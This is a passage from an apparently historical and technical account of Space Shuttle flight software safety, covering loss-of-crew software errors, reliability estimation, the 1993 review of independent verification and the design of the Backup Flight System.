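Before the first flight, engineers wrote 2,764 reports that turned out to describe real errors, spread over 16 major releases for testing and training. Orr has no direct record of how many of these errors could have killed a crew. A 1986 analysis found that about 1 in 50 later reports on the ascent and entry software described such an error. At that rate, about 55 of the 2,764 reports would have described one. Some of the early reports concerned other software, but Orr thinks the share was probably higher in the early releases.

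At that ratio, six of the 300 errors still present in January 1986 would have been loss-of-crew errors. Before flights resumed in September 1988, engineers found five such errors in software that had already flown. The agreement is only rough, since the 300 included errors unrelated to ascent or entry.

With two errors from earlier years, Orr's list comes to seven.

| Report | Found | Trigger | Orr's estimate | Missions exposed | Could the backup recover? |
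|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25365 | September 1981 | Third main engine fails about a second after the second | Below 1 in 240 | 1 | Yes, as it did in the simulator |
| 56938 | July 1984 | Two modules run in the same 40-millisecond cycle | 1 in 6 | One launch attempt, no flights | Only within four seconds |
| 63507 | March 1986 | Second engine fails just after the propellant valves start to move | Below 1 in 240 | 24 | No |
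| 54961 | April 1986 | Crew enters an invalid actuator number | About 1 in 1,000 | 14 | Yes |
| 65325 | July 1986 | Engines stop at an unusually low speed during an abort | About 1 in 10,000 | 24 | Yes, if the vehicle was still recoverable |
| 100775 | October 1986 | A data link fails and the crew reassigns the computers | 1 in 18 after the hardware fault | 17 | Yes |
| 100329 | April 1988 | An engine fails within 40 milliseconds after the boosters light | About 1 in 100,000 | 24 | Only if the crew noticed in time |

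These estimates are rough and do not all measure the same thing, so adding up the column would not give the total risk. Orr uses 1 in 240 as an upper limit, but it is NASA's estimate for a different event, in which an engine failure destroys the vehicle and the ejection seats fail to save the crew. For report 54961 he gives 1 in 1,000 but adds that the real chance of a disaster was "probably zero". The 1 in 18 for report 100775 applies only after a hardware fault, and the original analysis of that error gives about 2 percent, or 1 in 50.

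Even the number of errors differs between sources. The second error on the list never flew, so Orr elsewhere says that crews were exposed to six. He counts 17 severity 1 errors in released software, including three that flew in code that was never active. The National Research Council counted 16, of which eight had flown. It says that the Shuttle flew with the error described in report 51057, which was in the data passed to the backup, while Orr says engineers caught that error before flight. Both agree that no crew encountered a severity 1 error in flight.

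Report 65325 shows that some of these estimates were based on little evidence. During an abort, the software needed 480 milliseconds in an intermediate mode to switch from its ascent modules to its entry modules. If the vehicle was already slow enough for the next mode, the software moved on too soon and ran a mixture of ascent and entry modules. IBM could not reproduce this in a realistic simulation, because the simulated Shuttle always went out of control earlier. The verifiers had found the error only because, to save scarce testing time, they forced the change of mode with the engines still burning, which would have been catastrophic on a real flight.

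### The separation commands on STS-41D

Discovery came within seconds of flying with the error that has the highest estimate in the table. On June 25, 1984, NASA postponed the shuttle's first launch because the backup computer had failed. The next day, a computer detected a fault in one of the main engines during startup and shut down all three, four seconds before liftoff according to NASA and six according to Orr.

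An error that nobody yet knew about could upset the timing of the "arm" and "fire" commands for separating the boosters and the external tank. The commands went to the master events controller, an electronic switchboard in the rear of the orbiter. The interval between the two commands could be wrong even if all the equipment worked and the astronauts made no mistakes.

The backup might not have saved the crew. After trying to separate the boosters, the primary software disconnected their electrical power, as its requirements specified. The crew would have had four seconds to notice that the boosters were still attached and engage the backup.

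Workers took Discovery off the pad on July 14 to replace the faulty engine. IBM's report on the software error is dated July 23. Preparations continued for five weeks, until IBM's managers and engineers took their concern to NASA. NASA then arranged the hardware test that halted the launch. Programmers wrote a patch, and several sites tested it successfully. Arnold Aldrich, the manager of NASA's Shuttle project office in Houston, still added a day so that engineers could look for anything they had missed.

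Orr's claim that the management process "worked perfectly" is fair for the last days of August, but not for the earlier months. The software had passed every check before the June launch attempt, and since July no one had tested the belief that the hardware would cope. An engine that failed to start properly kept Discovery from flying with the error in June.

### Why error density does not give the chance of failure

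*Error density* is the number of errors divided by the amount of code. *Failure probability* is the chance that the system will fail during a stated period of use, such as one flight. When failures are rare, the chance that software will destroy the vehicle on one flight is roughly

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

with one term for each error. Here p is the chance that the flight triggers the error, and c is the chance that the triggered error then destroys the vehicle. Error density depends on how many terms there are, but not on how large they are. The STS-41D error and the engine-count error in report 100329 each add one to any tally, yet by Orr's estimates the first was about 17,000 times as likely to occur.

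An error can also become more likely to cause a failure when nobody touches the faulty code, as happened with report 100775. Each primary computer kept two copies of a record of the data lines it controlled, and it stopped itself if the copies differed. A routine that prepared data for the ground could leave a value at zero, so that the computer updated only one copy. At first this was harmless, because the computer handled changes to the data lines before other traffic. For the ninth flight, programmers changed that order to make the timing of input and output more regular. This made the old mistake dangerous, raising the chance of failure without adding to the number of errors. In a simulation in October 1986, trainers introduced a fault in one of three computers. That computer dropped out as they expected, but then the other two stopped as well.

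The chance of failure can, however, fall much faster than the number of errors. Errors with a large p soon occur, so testing and flying tend to remove the most dangerous ones first. If nobody had noticed the STS-41D error, it would have had a 92 percent chance of occurring at least once in the 14 flights up to Challenger's last. The engine-count error had only about 1 chance in 4,000 of occurring during the 24 flights that Orr lists. How much faster the chance of failure falls depends on how closely the tests resemble the conditions that matter, and trainers seldom simulated the worst aborts.

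### NASA's estimates

NASA eventually estimated that the first flight had a 1 in 600 chance that an error in the orbiter's software would cause a catastrophe during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. By STS-133, in 2011, the estimated chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent was 1 in 4,400. Software was the seventh-largest risk on the first flight and the sixth-largest on STS-133.

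Nobody had the figure of 1 in 600 in 1981. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) took the risk model that NASA used at the end of the program and applied it to important earlier flights, using what engineers had learned in 30 years. The model lists the ways a vehicle could be lost and gives each a probability. Its estimate of how dangerous the first flight had been is therefore a judgment in hindsight. It also isn't an independent check on Orr's list, because Orr says that analysis he contributed to led NASA to add the primary software to the model.

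The two estimates suggest that the software became about seven times safer. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first estimate leaves out any software catastrophe that the crew could have survived by ejecting, and later crews had no ejection seats. But the Shuttle's other risks fell by about as much. The estimated chance of losing the vehicle and crew from any cause fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software made up about 2 percent of the total both times. Hamlin found that the overall risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents.

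### What 135 flights can show

Suppose the software had the same chance p of a catastrophic failure on every flight. The chance of 135 flights without one is (1 − p)¹³⁵. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.022, or 1 in 45. The record therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk was below 1 in 45 per flight. Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives about the same answer.

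If the risk had stayed at 1 in 600 throughout, the chance of no failures in 135 flights would still have been 80 percent. At 1 in 4,400, it would have been 97 percent. The flight record fits both figures well, so we can't use it to determine which is closer to the true risk. NASA would have needed about 13,200 flights without a failure, almost a hundred times as many as the Shuttle made, to show by flying alone that the risk was below 1 in 4,400.

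Even the limit of 1 in 45 holds only if every flight tested the same program, but the code changed about once a year and the mission data changed for every flight. An early flight is weak evidence about code written ten years later. The flights also seldom tested the conditions that mattered most. Only one Shuttle lost a main engine during ascent, in July 1985, and it still reached orbit.

### A billion hours

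For the most critical aircraft systems, engineers often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets such a target.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once per billion hours on average, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one system. A thousand copies running at once would still take more than three centuries. The copies would also have to face the same range of conditions as real flights, and a simulator can repeat a mistaken assumption in the program, as MIT's did with the delay in the lunar module's engine. If the tests uncovered an error and somebody corrected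 it, the count of failure-free hours would strictly have to restart at zero.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered a person who starts with no view about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for some time without failing. That person should give it about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 135 flights without a software catastrophe, that would mean about an even chance of another 135 without one.

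### Process evidence and prior belief

IBM accepted that it could not demonstrate such low failure rates by testing. According to the National Research Council's account of Ted Keller's talk, demonstrating a rate of one in ten million hours or less would take far longer than the software's working life. IBM relied on its process instead, reasoning that if the process was stable and programmers followed it, the record of earlier versions should predict the error density of the next one. The company then treated failures as proportional to error density.

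Keller and Norman Schneidewind of the Naval Postgraduate School described the models behind such predictions in *Applying Reliability Models to the Space Shuttle* (1992). In Schneidewind's model, people find errors at a rate that falls exponentially. If they find *a* errors a month at the start and the rate declines at a speed *b*, the number still to be found after *t* months is

(*a*/*b*) × e^(−*bt*)

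With made-up values of 2 errors a month for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, the program starts with 20 errors. After 30 months about one remains, and the team should expect to wait around ten months to find it. Managers could use this estimate to decide whether to keep testing. It is less reliable for a program that keeps changing, like the Shuttle software, in which every version mixed new code with code up to 15 years old.

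The weak step in IBM's argument is inferring failures from error density. This inference holds only if the average error is about as dangerous in one version of the software as in the next. That assumption may be reasonable for minor errors, which were numerous, but it is much harder to defend for loss-of-crew errors, because Orr's list included only seven and their estimated probabilities ranged from 1 in 6 to 1 in 100,000.

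Evidence about the development process can still justify a belief about the software before it flies, and that belief affects what can be concluded from the flights. Suppose a manager is 90 percent sure that the process has left no catastrophic error, and thinks that software with such an error would fail about once in 45 flights. After 135 flights without a failure, the manager should be about 99.5 percent sure. But if software with such an error would fail only once in 4,400 flights, the same record raises the manager's confidence to just 90.3 percent. Successful flights quickly rule out bad software but do little to distinguish excellent software from good software, so nearly all the confidence that software is excellent has to come from the earlier belief.

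Sources disagree about how much confidence a careful process justifies. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concluded that developers of dependable systems use the same underlying methods as other developers, with far more reviewing, documenting and testing, and that these methods cannot dependably deliver complex modern software. A paper published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) treats the Shuttle, with its "extraordinarily low level of software errors in flight", as proof that software can be more reliable than it usually is. The two positions are compatible, because one exceptional project can show that a result is possible without showing that the same methods will achieve it elsewhere.

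The best support for IBM's confidence may be that Orr lists no further loss-of-crew error found in flown software between September 1988 and the last flight in July 2011, although engineers went on reading the code and crews went on training with failures. This is better evidence than the flights alone, because engineers and crews could examine situations that no flight produced. Its strength still depends on how well they looked. The 1981 search for multi-pass errors had seemed successful for more than four years before programmers found an error, described in report 63507, in code that the search had covered.

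## Independent verification and the 1993 review

Most of the people who checked the primary software for errors worked for IBM, which wrote it. In 1988, after the Challenger accident, NASA hired a second company to check the software. Four years later, NASA planned to drop that second check to save money. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson chaired the National Research Council committee that examined the plan and then the whole software process.

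### Three kinds of independence

The committee judged a checking group's independence from the developers in three respects. *Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in developing the system, form their own understanding of it and use their own tools. If they must share a tool with the developers, they should test it separately, so that a fault in the tool does not cause both groups to miss the same error. *Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to an outside organization and decide for themselves what to examine, how to do it and which problems to pursue. *Financial independence* means that someone outside the development program controls their budget.

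| Group | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's verification team | Partial: different people, same company | Partial: a separate manager within IBM | None |
| Intermetrics, the outside contractor | Good | Little: NASA's software control board chose what it could examine | Little: the Shuttle program paid it |
| NASA's safety office in Houston | Weak in practice: few software staff | Good: it reported to the center's director | Partial: some money came from the Shuttle program |

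IBM's verifiers knew the software well, but they shared the developers' corporate culture and were exposed to pressure from colleagues. Intermetrics was a separate company with its own analysis tools, though it had some connection to the development work because it also supplied the compiler for the Shuttle's programming language.

The safety office had too few people working on software to have much technical independence, although the committee did not rate that independence. Of the office's nearly 400 staff, 16 supported the flight software, and only one civil servant worked on software safety. The National Research Council thought one person could do little more than attend meetings. NASA's headquarters safety office was entirely outside the program, but it could only give advice.

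Independence also has a drawback. Air Force representatives told the committee that the further checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them.

### From Feynman's praise to an outside contract

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described how NASA had gradually relaxed its standards for the solid rocket boosters and main engines. He saw no such decline in the software, and called the checking system and attitude "of the highest quality". He singled out a verification group that treated the programmers as adversaries and tested their work as a customer would.

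Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because the Shuttle had been flying for so long. Feynman also warned against this, arguing that even a small change in one part of a program could cause errors in another. He said that if NASA wanted to save money, it should make fewer changes and keep testing each one thoroughly.

Feynman's praise needs some qualification. He called the verification group completely independent, but it belonged to IBM. In 1986, four of the seven loss-of-crew errors on Orr's list were found in software that had already flown. Feynman was right that standards had not slipped, but a careful process had still missed serious errors.

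In January 1988, an earlier committee of the Council questioned how independent IBM's verification could be when IBM also wrote the software. It recommended that a body outside the Shuttle program approve that verification. A House committee shared its concerns, and in May NASA expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics to begin the outside review.

According to the National Research Council, the independent verification effort began with 40 people covering 15 areas and had shrunk to 24 people covering six by 1992. The dropped areas included preparing the software for individual missions, where wrong constants had already caused serious errors. In 1991, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended moving the review outside the program's control. The program office instead planned to end it by October 1992, arguing that the software and its development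 process were mature.

NASA asked Leveson's committee to consider that plan first. In July 1992, the committee reported that the process was "not adequate" without the outside review, and that ending the review would harm the software's quality and safety.

### What the outside reviewers caught

By then, Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports. Twelve described severity 1 errors and three described severity 1N errors, both of which could kill a crew. According to the National Research Council, the rest of the process had missed these errors.

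Four of the severity 1 reports concerned the way the primary and backup software worked together. One error could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have caused the loss of the orbiter and crew if the astronauts had needed the backup during an aborted ascent. Neither IBM's inspectors nor Rockwell's looked beyond the description of the other company's software, but Intermetrics had instructions to look at both companies' software.

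Another finding concerned the Shuttle's new computers, which used 20-bit memory addresses instead of 16-bit ones. Programmers had used some address bits that the processor reserved for low-level instructions, so the program could have jumped to an unknown location. Intermetrics wrote five reports on the problem. Engineers graded them severity 4 or 5, the lowest grades, because the fix required changes only to documents and the compiler, so the grades reflected how easy the problem was to fix more than how much harm it could have done.

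The committee did not say how many of the 12 severity 1 errors had already flown, or how many the later laboratory tests and crew training would have exposed. The figures therefore show that outsiders found dangerous errors others had overlooked, but not that all of them would otherwise have reached a flight. NASA also did not always consider such errors urgent. It granted waivers for six of the seven severity 1 errors that Intermetrics found in its work on abort scenarios.

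### The rendezvous error on Endeavour

In May 1992, while the committee was still at work, the crew of Endeavour's first flight tried to reach an Intelsat communications satellite. A program called the Lambert Targeting Routine was supposed to calculate the engine firings for the rendezvous. It worked by repeatedly improving a trial value until the result settled, or *converged*, but on this flight it failed to converge.

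The National Research Council traced the failure to a mismatch in numerical precision. The software stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision, which keeps more digits, but stored the limits on the calculation in single precision.

To illustrate such a mismatch with made-up numbers, suppose the correct answer is 1.2345675 and the upper limit should be 1.2345679. If the variable for the limit holds only seven digits and drops the rest, it stores 1.234567. The correct answer is now above the stored limit, so the routine can never accept it.

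NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers worked around the problem by sending up suitable position and velocity values from the ground.

IBM had followed the requirements, which specified the precision of these variables. Ted Keller of IBM told Aviation Week that the software "had been properly coded by IBM and therefore passed all preflight tests". Verification had confirmed that the code met the requirements, but validation had not caught the error in them. Shuttle programmers normally used single precision because memory had been scarce. The computers' memory had since more than doubled, but the committee saw no sign that anyone had considered changing the old single-precision variables. Rockwell's rules for the backup required a written justification before a programmer put a double-precision result into a single-precision variable. IBM's inspection rules did not prohibit the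 practice, and NASA had no common standard for its contractors.

NASA had come close to examining the faulty code. After an earlier precision error, the control board asked for a search for similar errors. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 assignments in the primary software that mixed the two precisions. But before the STS-39 flight in April 1991, NASA saved money by restricting the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which did not include rendezvous.

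The committee believed that Intermetrics might well have found the error if the analysis had continued. That is plausible but uncertain, because a 1991 update introduced the error and the search may have covered an older version. The committee also used the case to argue for financial independence, since the program office had paid for the search and decided where to stop it. But an independent group with the same small budget might also have put safety-critical functions first, so it would have needed more money as well.

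### Gaps in the rest of the process

The committee's 1993 final report described weaknesses that an outside contractor could only partly make up for. One was that inspectors paid limited attention to *off-nominal cases*, situations outside the planned course of a flight, such as a hardware failure or a crew error. A NASA-sponsored study by Herbert Hecht found that rare conditions were the leading cause of errors discovered late in the testing of two versions of the software. He estimated that handling these conditions better at earlier stages could have prevented more than half of the failures, and over two-thirds of those in the most severe classes.

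The National Research Council attributed nine severity 1 errors that had flown to off-nominal cases, although elsewhere it counted only eight such errors from all causes. Orr's list supports the link to off-nominal cases, because six of its seven errors could be triggered only by an equipment failure, an abort or a crew mistake.

Requirements were another weak point. Inspectors checked a module's design against its requirements, but they generally did not ask whether the requirements suited the actual computers and vehicle. NASA made the "flight software community" responsible for the requirements, a term that covered nearly everyone involved. After the Endeavour flight, members of this community blamed one another.

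The software work also had little connection with NASA's analysis of hazards, the conditions that could lead to an accident. In 1979, the contractor TRW identified 38 potentially hazardous things the orbiter's software could do. By 1992, the software developers seemed unaware of the analysis. The only person the National Research Council found who knew of it worked at NASA headquarters and had helped write it while at TRW. Without an up-to-date version, engineers largely had to start again each time they judged how dangerous a proposed change might be.

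The formal process required the control board to decide every discrepancy report, but the committee accidentally found three exceptions. Engineers had originally graded these reports severity 1 or 1N and later downgraded them to 5, and one NASA manager signed them off without the board.

One of the three reports described a valid and previously unknown way for the solid rocket boosters to separate too early. The manager closed the report because NASA had already accepted early separation as a hazard. Nobody told the people who kept the hazard records that software could also cause it. In another case, engineers analyzed a suspected power failure and concluded that it could not happen. The committee objected that neither the board nor, apparently, the safety office had reviewed that conclusion.

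The committee also asked how NASA decided what to do with a discrepancy report, but nobody could produce a document that explained the process. The program office had to write a description from what people in several organizations knew, and NASA could lose that knowledge when they retired or changed jobs.

### Whether the extra check was worth its cost

The program office agreed that the outside review was useful and said it would keep the review if money were not a constraint. It argued that the review did not reduce the risk enough to justify $3.2 million a year, about 3 percent of what NASA spent on the software.

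A rough calculation shows that this doubt was reasonable. Endeavour had cost about $2 billion to build, so counting only the value of the orbiters, the review would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of losing one by 1 in 625. At the 1992 rate of eight flights a year, that is 1 in 5,000 per flight. NASA's 2011 estimate of the chance of any catastrophic software error during ascent was only slightly higher, at 1 in 4,400.

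However, the calculation leaves out the value of the crew's lives and the cost of grounding the fleet after an accident. The 2011 estimate also applies to software that outsiders had helped to check, so it doesn't show how high the risk would have been without their help.

The National Research Council argued that the cost of independent verification was clearly justified in proportion to the potential losses. This argument is weak on its own, because it would justify almost any check on a crewed spacecraft, however few errors it found. The committee's better evidence was the potentially fatal errors that the outside reviewers had found. The committee also had a good answer to the claim that the software was mature, since the two latest updates had changed 60,000 lines, about a tenth of the primary and backup software combined, and NASA was planning more changes for new hardware.

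As an alternative, Houston's safety office proposed taking over part of the work, but its staff would have checked only whether contractors followed their procedures, without examining the software itself. Such a check would probably have missed the Endeavour error, because IBM had correctly implemented a requirement that was itself wrong.

IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the engine-control software, all objected to the words "not adequate" because each thought the evidence did not support that verdict on its own part of the work. They may each have been right, but the committee was judging the whole process, and some of the worst errors were at the interfaces between different companies' software. NASA had also asked the committee not to evaluate Intermetrics' performance. The committee found this restriction difficult because the case for keeping the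 review depended partly on the reviewers' ability.

NASA accepted the recommendation and made the outside review a permanent part of the program. Intermetrics still received its money and direction from the Shuttle program office. In its final report, the committee recommended moving responsibility for the review outside the program, as the Council's earlier committee had done in 1988 and the General Accounting Office in 1991.

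## The Backup Flight System

If one of the Shuttle's four primary computers broke down, the other three still worked, but a single software error could stop all four at once. Jack Garman, who had advised continuing the Apollo 11 landing despite its computer alarms, was deputy chief of NASA's Spacecraft Software Division when the Shuttle first flew. In *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, Garman (1981) writes that NASA found this risk unbearable and decided in 1976 to put different software in the fifth computer.

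The idea for a backup came from a panel that reviewed the plans for the Enterprise landing tests. Chevers writes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the panel worried about the complicated method for synchronizing four computers and the lack of any direct manual control. Apollo crews, by contrast, could bypass the electronics and fire the small jets themselves. The panel recommended that the landing tests use a simple backup, which NASA could remove once it trusted the primary software.

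The first version of the backup software took up about 12,000 words of memory, half of them for flight control. It was originally meant only to hold the vehicle steady while the crew bailed out. For flights to orbit, the backup also needed navigation and guidance, because some aborts required circling the Earth once before landing. It grew to almost 100,000 words.

NASA considered a complete second version of the primary software, written by people with no contact with the first team. Humphrey and Price explain in *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* that this would have cost too much and duplicated functions that a backup did not need. NASA chose a smaller program by "semi-isolated" programmers. It still intended to remove the backup after the four test flights, but reports of errors in the primary software were declining gradually instead of stopping, and NASA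 planned many more changes. The backup flew on all 135 missions.

### What the two programs shared

| | Primary software | Backup software |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | IBM | Rockwell, Draper Laboratory and Intermetrics |
| Operating system | IBM's, driven by priorities | Rockwell's, with fixed time slots |
| Flight code | IBM's | Separate and much smaller |
| Requirements | Common specifications | The same |
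| Language and compiler | HAL/S, from Intermetrics | The same |
| Computer | IBM AP-101 | The same |
| Sensor data | Requested by the primary | Overheard until the crew engaged the backup |

Rockwell held the contract for the backup but did not write all of it. Draper Laboratory, formerly the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, programmed guidance, navigation and control. Intermetrics programmed the sequences of timed commands and the monitoring of the orbiter's systems. Intermetrics had already written this part of the backup when NASA hired it in 1988 to check the Shuttle software from outside.

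The common requirements were probably the most serious shared dependency. According to Tomayko, Rockwell also wrote the detailed requirements that IBM coded from, so one misunderstanding at Rockwell could have entered both programs. The compiler, which translated the programmers' code into machine instructions, was another risk. In June 1983, days before the seventh flight, an IBM employee discovered an error in the compiler's latest release. IBM had already used that release on more than 200 modules and had to check them all.

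The testing was not fully separate either. To save money, the backup's testers reused data from the primary's tests wherever they could. In one case the two programs' results matched closely, but both were wrong. Chevers says the mistake would not have mattered much in flight, but it led the testers to do more analysis of their own.

### Listening without control

The backup had to track the Shuttle's position and motion throughout ascent and descent. The computers exchanged data with the sensors over shared lines called *buses*. When a primary computer requested a reading from a sensor, the backup could also read the reply on the bus. The backup used these readings to run its own navigation and guidance, but its flight commands had no effect until the crew engaged it.

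This arrangement created a path by which a failing primary could mislead the backup. Humphrey and Price describe several protections:

- The backup accepted only the few items from the primary that it needed to follow the flight.
- It compared the copies of those items from the different primary computers and took a vote.
- It checked that the result was reasonable.
- It accepted sensor data only within a set window of time.

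If the backup detected an unexpected data request, it stopped listening to every bus involved. The backup sent no software-generated data to the primary, so an error in the backup could not corrupt the primary's calculations.

### The red button

The commander and the pilot each had a button on the hand controller to engage the backup. Mullane (2015) recalls a fellow astronaut calling it an "I'm dying button". Pressing it gave the fifth computer control of the buses, sensors, control surfaces and displays that it needed.

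The backup then restarted its software and read the current state of the equipment, so that its first commands would not jerk the control surfaces. It also checked whether the primary had finished critical sequences, such as the commands for dropping the boosters, and repeated any that had failed. Doing so might have saved Discovery from the 1984 separation error, but only within the four-second limit.

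Crews also had to decide quickly whether to switch to the backup in other emergencies. Once the primary stopped requesting sensor data, the backup received none and could only extrapolate from old readings. Meanwhile, the unstable vehicle might be approaching a state from which no software could recover it. NASA trained astronauts to choose quickly, although their usual rule was to stay with the primary when in doubt.

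Garman says that the crew also could not switch back to the primary, but does not explain why. One likely obstacle is that the primary accepted no data from the backup, so it could not readily catch up with a flight it no longer controlled. However, a training manual, *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, mentions a process for disengaging the backup. The ban on switching back therefore probably applied to ascent and descent, since in orbit a crew had time to reload the primary software.

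An automatic switch would have been faster than an astronaut, but it needed a reliable way to detect that the primary system had failed. *Risk Management in Fly-by-Wire Systems* (Knoll, 1993) describes a NASA experiment with automatic switching on an F-8 research aircraft. Engineers deliberately introduced software errors into the primary system, and the backup took over automatically 22 times in six flights. The aircraft returned to its primary software 18 times, so the engineers could test several takeovers on one flight. On the Shuttle, a false alarm from an automatic switch would have committed the crew to the backup for the rest of the ascent or descent.

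### A priority scheduler that had to keep time

The primary and the backup scheduled work in incompatible ways, the primary by priority and the backup in fixed time slots. Rockwell, which wrote the backup's operating system, had wanted time slots in the primary too, and argued from 1973 to 1975 that a priority-driven system would never work. IBM, with NASA's support, proposed a priority system similar to Apollo's and won.

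The backup ran in fixed time slots and needed data at fixed times. The primary's scheduler could delay a routine data request whenever something more urgent came up, and the backup might then treat the late request as corrupted traffic. IBM had to make the primary request data at regular times without replacing its scheduler.

The solution was a cycle counter, kept by a high-priority process. Programmers used it to schedule nearly all repeating jobs, so a job might start on cycles 4, 8 and 12, for example, instead of at its own time. The scheduler could still interrupt one job to run another, but data requests now normally appeared on the buses at predictable moments. Garman reports that the change at first made the primary more efficient because it grouped much of the input and output together.

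IBM made these changes late in development and left a few repeating jobs off the counter. One of those jobs contributed to the timing error that stopped the first launch attempt in April 1981.

An overload of the primary could also disrupt the backup. The primary would postpone its less important work and carry on, which was the main advantage of its design. But if the postponed work included data requests, the backup could stop listening to the affected buses. The backup was therefore most likely to lose its data when the primary was overloaded, which was also when the crew was most likely to need the backup.

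NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* says that designers were told the backup must not degrade the primary's reliability or performance in any way. They could keep faulty data out of the primary, but they had to change its design to accommodate the backup. Knoll concluded that the primary software would have been a different program without the backup.

### Evidence that the backup would have worked

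In 1981, the backup took over successfully in the simulator when the primary computers locked up. Orr records that it did so again in October 1986, when a simulated hardware fault made all three primary computers in the exercise drop out. Both failures surprised the crews and trainers, so they are better evidence that the backup works than a rehearsed switch would be.

The backup could end a computer lock-up, but the crew might still not have landed safely. The 1981 exercise was a contingency abort, and the *Shuttle Crew Operations Manual*, from a later period, warns that the backup did not support such aborts, partly because it could not control the vehicle's roll with a single engine running.

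Testers also worried about the backup taking over a vehicle already in trouble. Most of their standard cases came from tests of the primary and began under fairly normal conditions. Before the first orbital flight, they devised about 100 harder cases and combined them into 37 test runs. All but a few succeeded, and Chevers blames the rest on procedural mistakes or misunderstandings about the test. NASA planned to engage the backup in orbit and use it to fire the maneuvering engines. It later dropped the test because the flight schedule was full and confidence in the backup was high, and no crew ever engaged the backup in flight.

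Orr judged that the backup system could not have saved the vehicle from three errors in the software that connected the propellant tanks (reports 63507, 50788 and 100762). These errors would have left the small jets without propellant, whichever program was in control. Only the first error was in software that flew.

The error in report 51057 was in the interface between the two programs. Before launch, the primary passed the backup a set of guidance values adjusted for that day's winds. In a version prepared for the eighth mission, two pairs of these values were in the reverse of the order the backup required. The primary would have flown correctly, but if the crew had engaged the backup during ascent, its guidance would certainly have gone wrong.

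IBM had released the change without checking its effect on the backup. Engineers found the error in March 1983, as soon as they ran the two programs together to prepare for crew training. If the error had flown, a normal mission could not have revealed it, because the values did harm only after a switch to the backup.

### Do separate programs fail separately?

Mullane defends the backup by arguing that separate programmers at IBM and Rockwell were unlikely to make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later chaired the review of the Shuttle software, published an experiment on a stronger form of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They tested whether programs written separately fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on a given input does not change the probability that another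 will fail on it.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

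Programmers can fail together without copying each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had set out the mathematics a year earlier. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on 10 percent of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. Independence would predict a joint failure on 1 in 1,000,000. But on a hard input both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so the true rate is

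0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

Critics replied that students doing a class exercise were a poor guide to professional teams. Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, who pioneered the use of several versions, thought that a stricter development process would prevent many shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson answered that they had claimed only that designers should not calculate reliability as if failures were independent, not that extra versions were useless.

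Their own data show a large benefit. The average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, but an average pair failed together on only about 13. A perfect switch to a second program would therefore have prevented about 98 percent of failures. If failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures per pair would have been less than one. The exact figures do not apply to the Shuttle, because its backup did a smaller job with a different operating system but depended on the primary for data. But the test in which both Shuttle programs were wrong confirms that they could share a mistake.

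### Garman's doubt

Garman wrote in 1981 that people within the project still argued over whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall. It protected against errors common to the four primary computers, but it added complexity and might have become a "crutch". He later told Tomayko that adding the backup had probably done the system more harm than good. He thought it had taken pressure off the primary's developers, because the crew's survival no longer depended on their software alone, and had forced compromises in their design. Garman was not a neutral judge, since his division managed the primary software and a different part of NASA managed the backup.

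A simple model shows how much damage his argument requires. Let *p* be the chance that the primary software would fail catastrophically on a flight if there were no backup. Suppose that adding the backup multiplies this chance by *k*, and that the backup rescues a fraction *b* of the failures. The chance of a loss is then

*k* × *p* × (1 − *b*)

which is lower than *p* as long as *k* is below 1/(1 − *b*).

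Six of the loss-of-crew errors on Orr's list were in software that flew, and he thought the backup would have recovered from three of them without further conditions. Counting each error equally gives *b* = 1/2, so the backup would have had to double the primary's chance of failure to cancel its benefit. If the 1981 lock-up is excluded because the backup did not support that kind of abort, *b* falls to 1/3 and a 50 percent increase would cancel the benefit.

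The model leaves out dangers created by having two programs, such as the error Intermetrics later found in their interaction that could have shut down all the main engines. No one measured *k*, and no one can derive it from the flight record, because NASA never flew the Shuttle to orbit without a backup. Still, an increase of 50 to 100 percent is a lot to attribute to some late scheduling changes and a possible loss of urgency among programmers. The backup probably reduced the risk, but by much less than one would expect from two independent programs.

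## The timing error that stopped the first Shuttle launch

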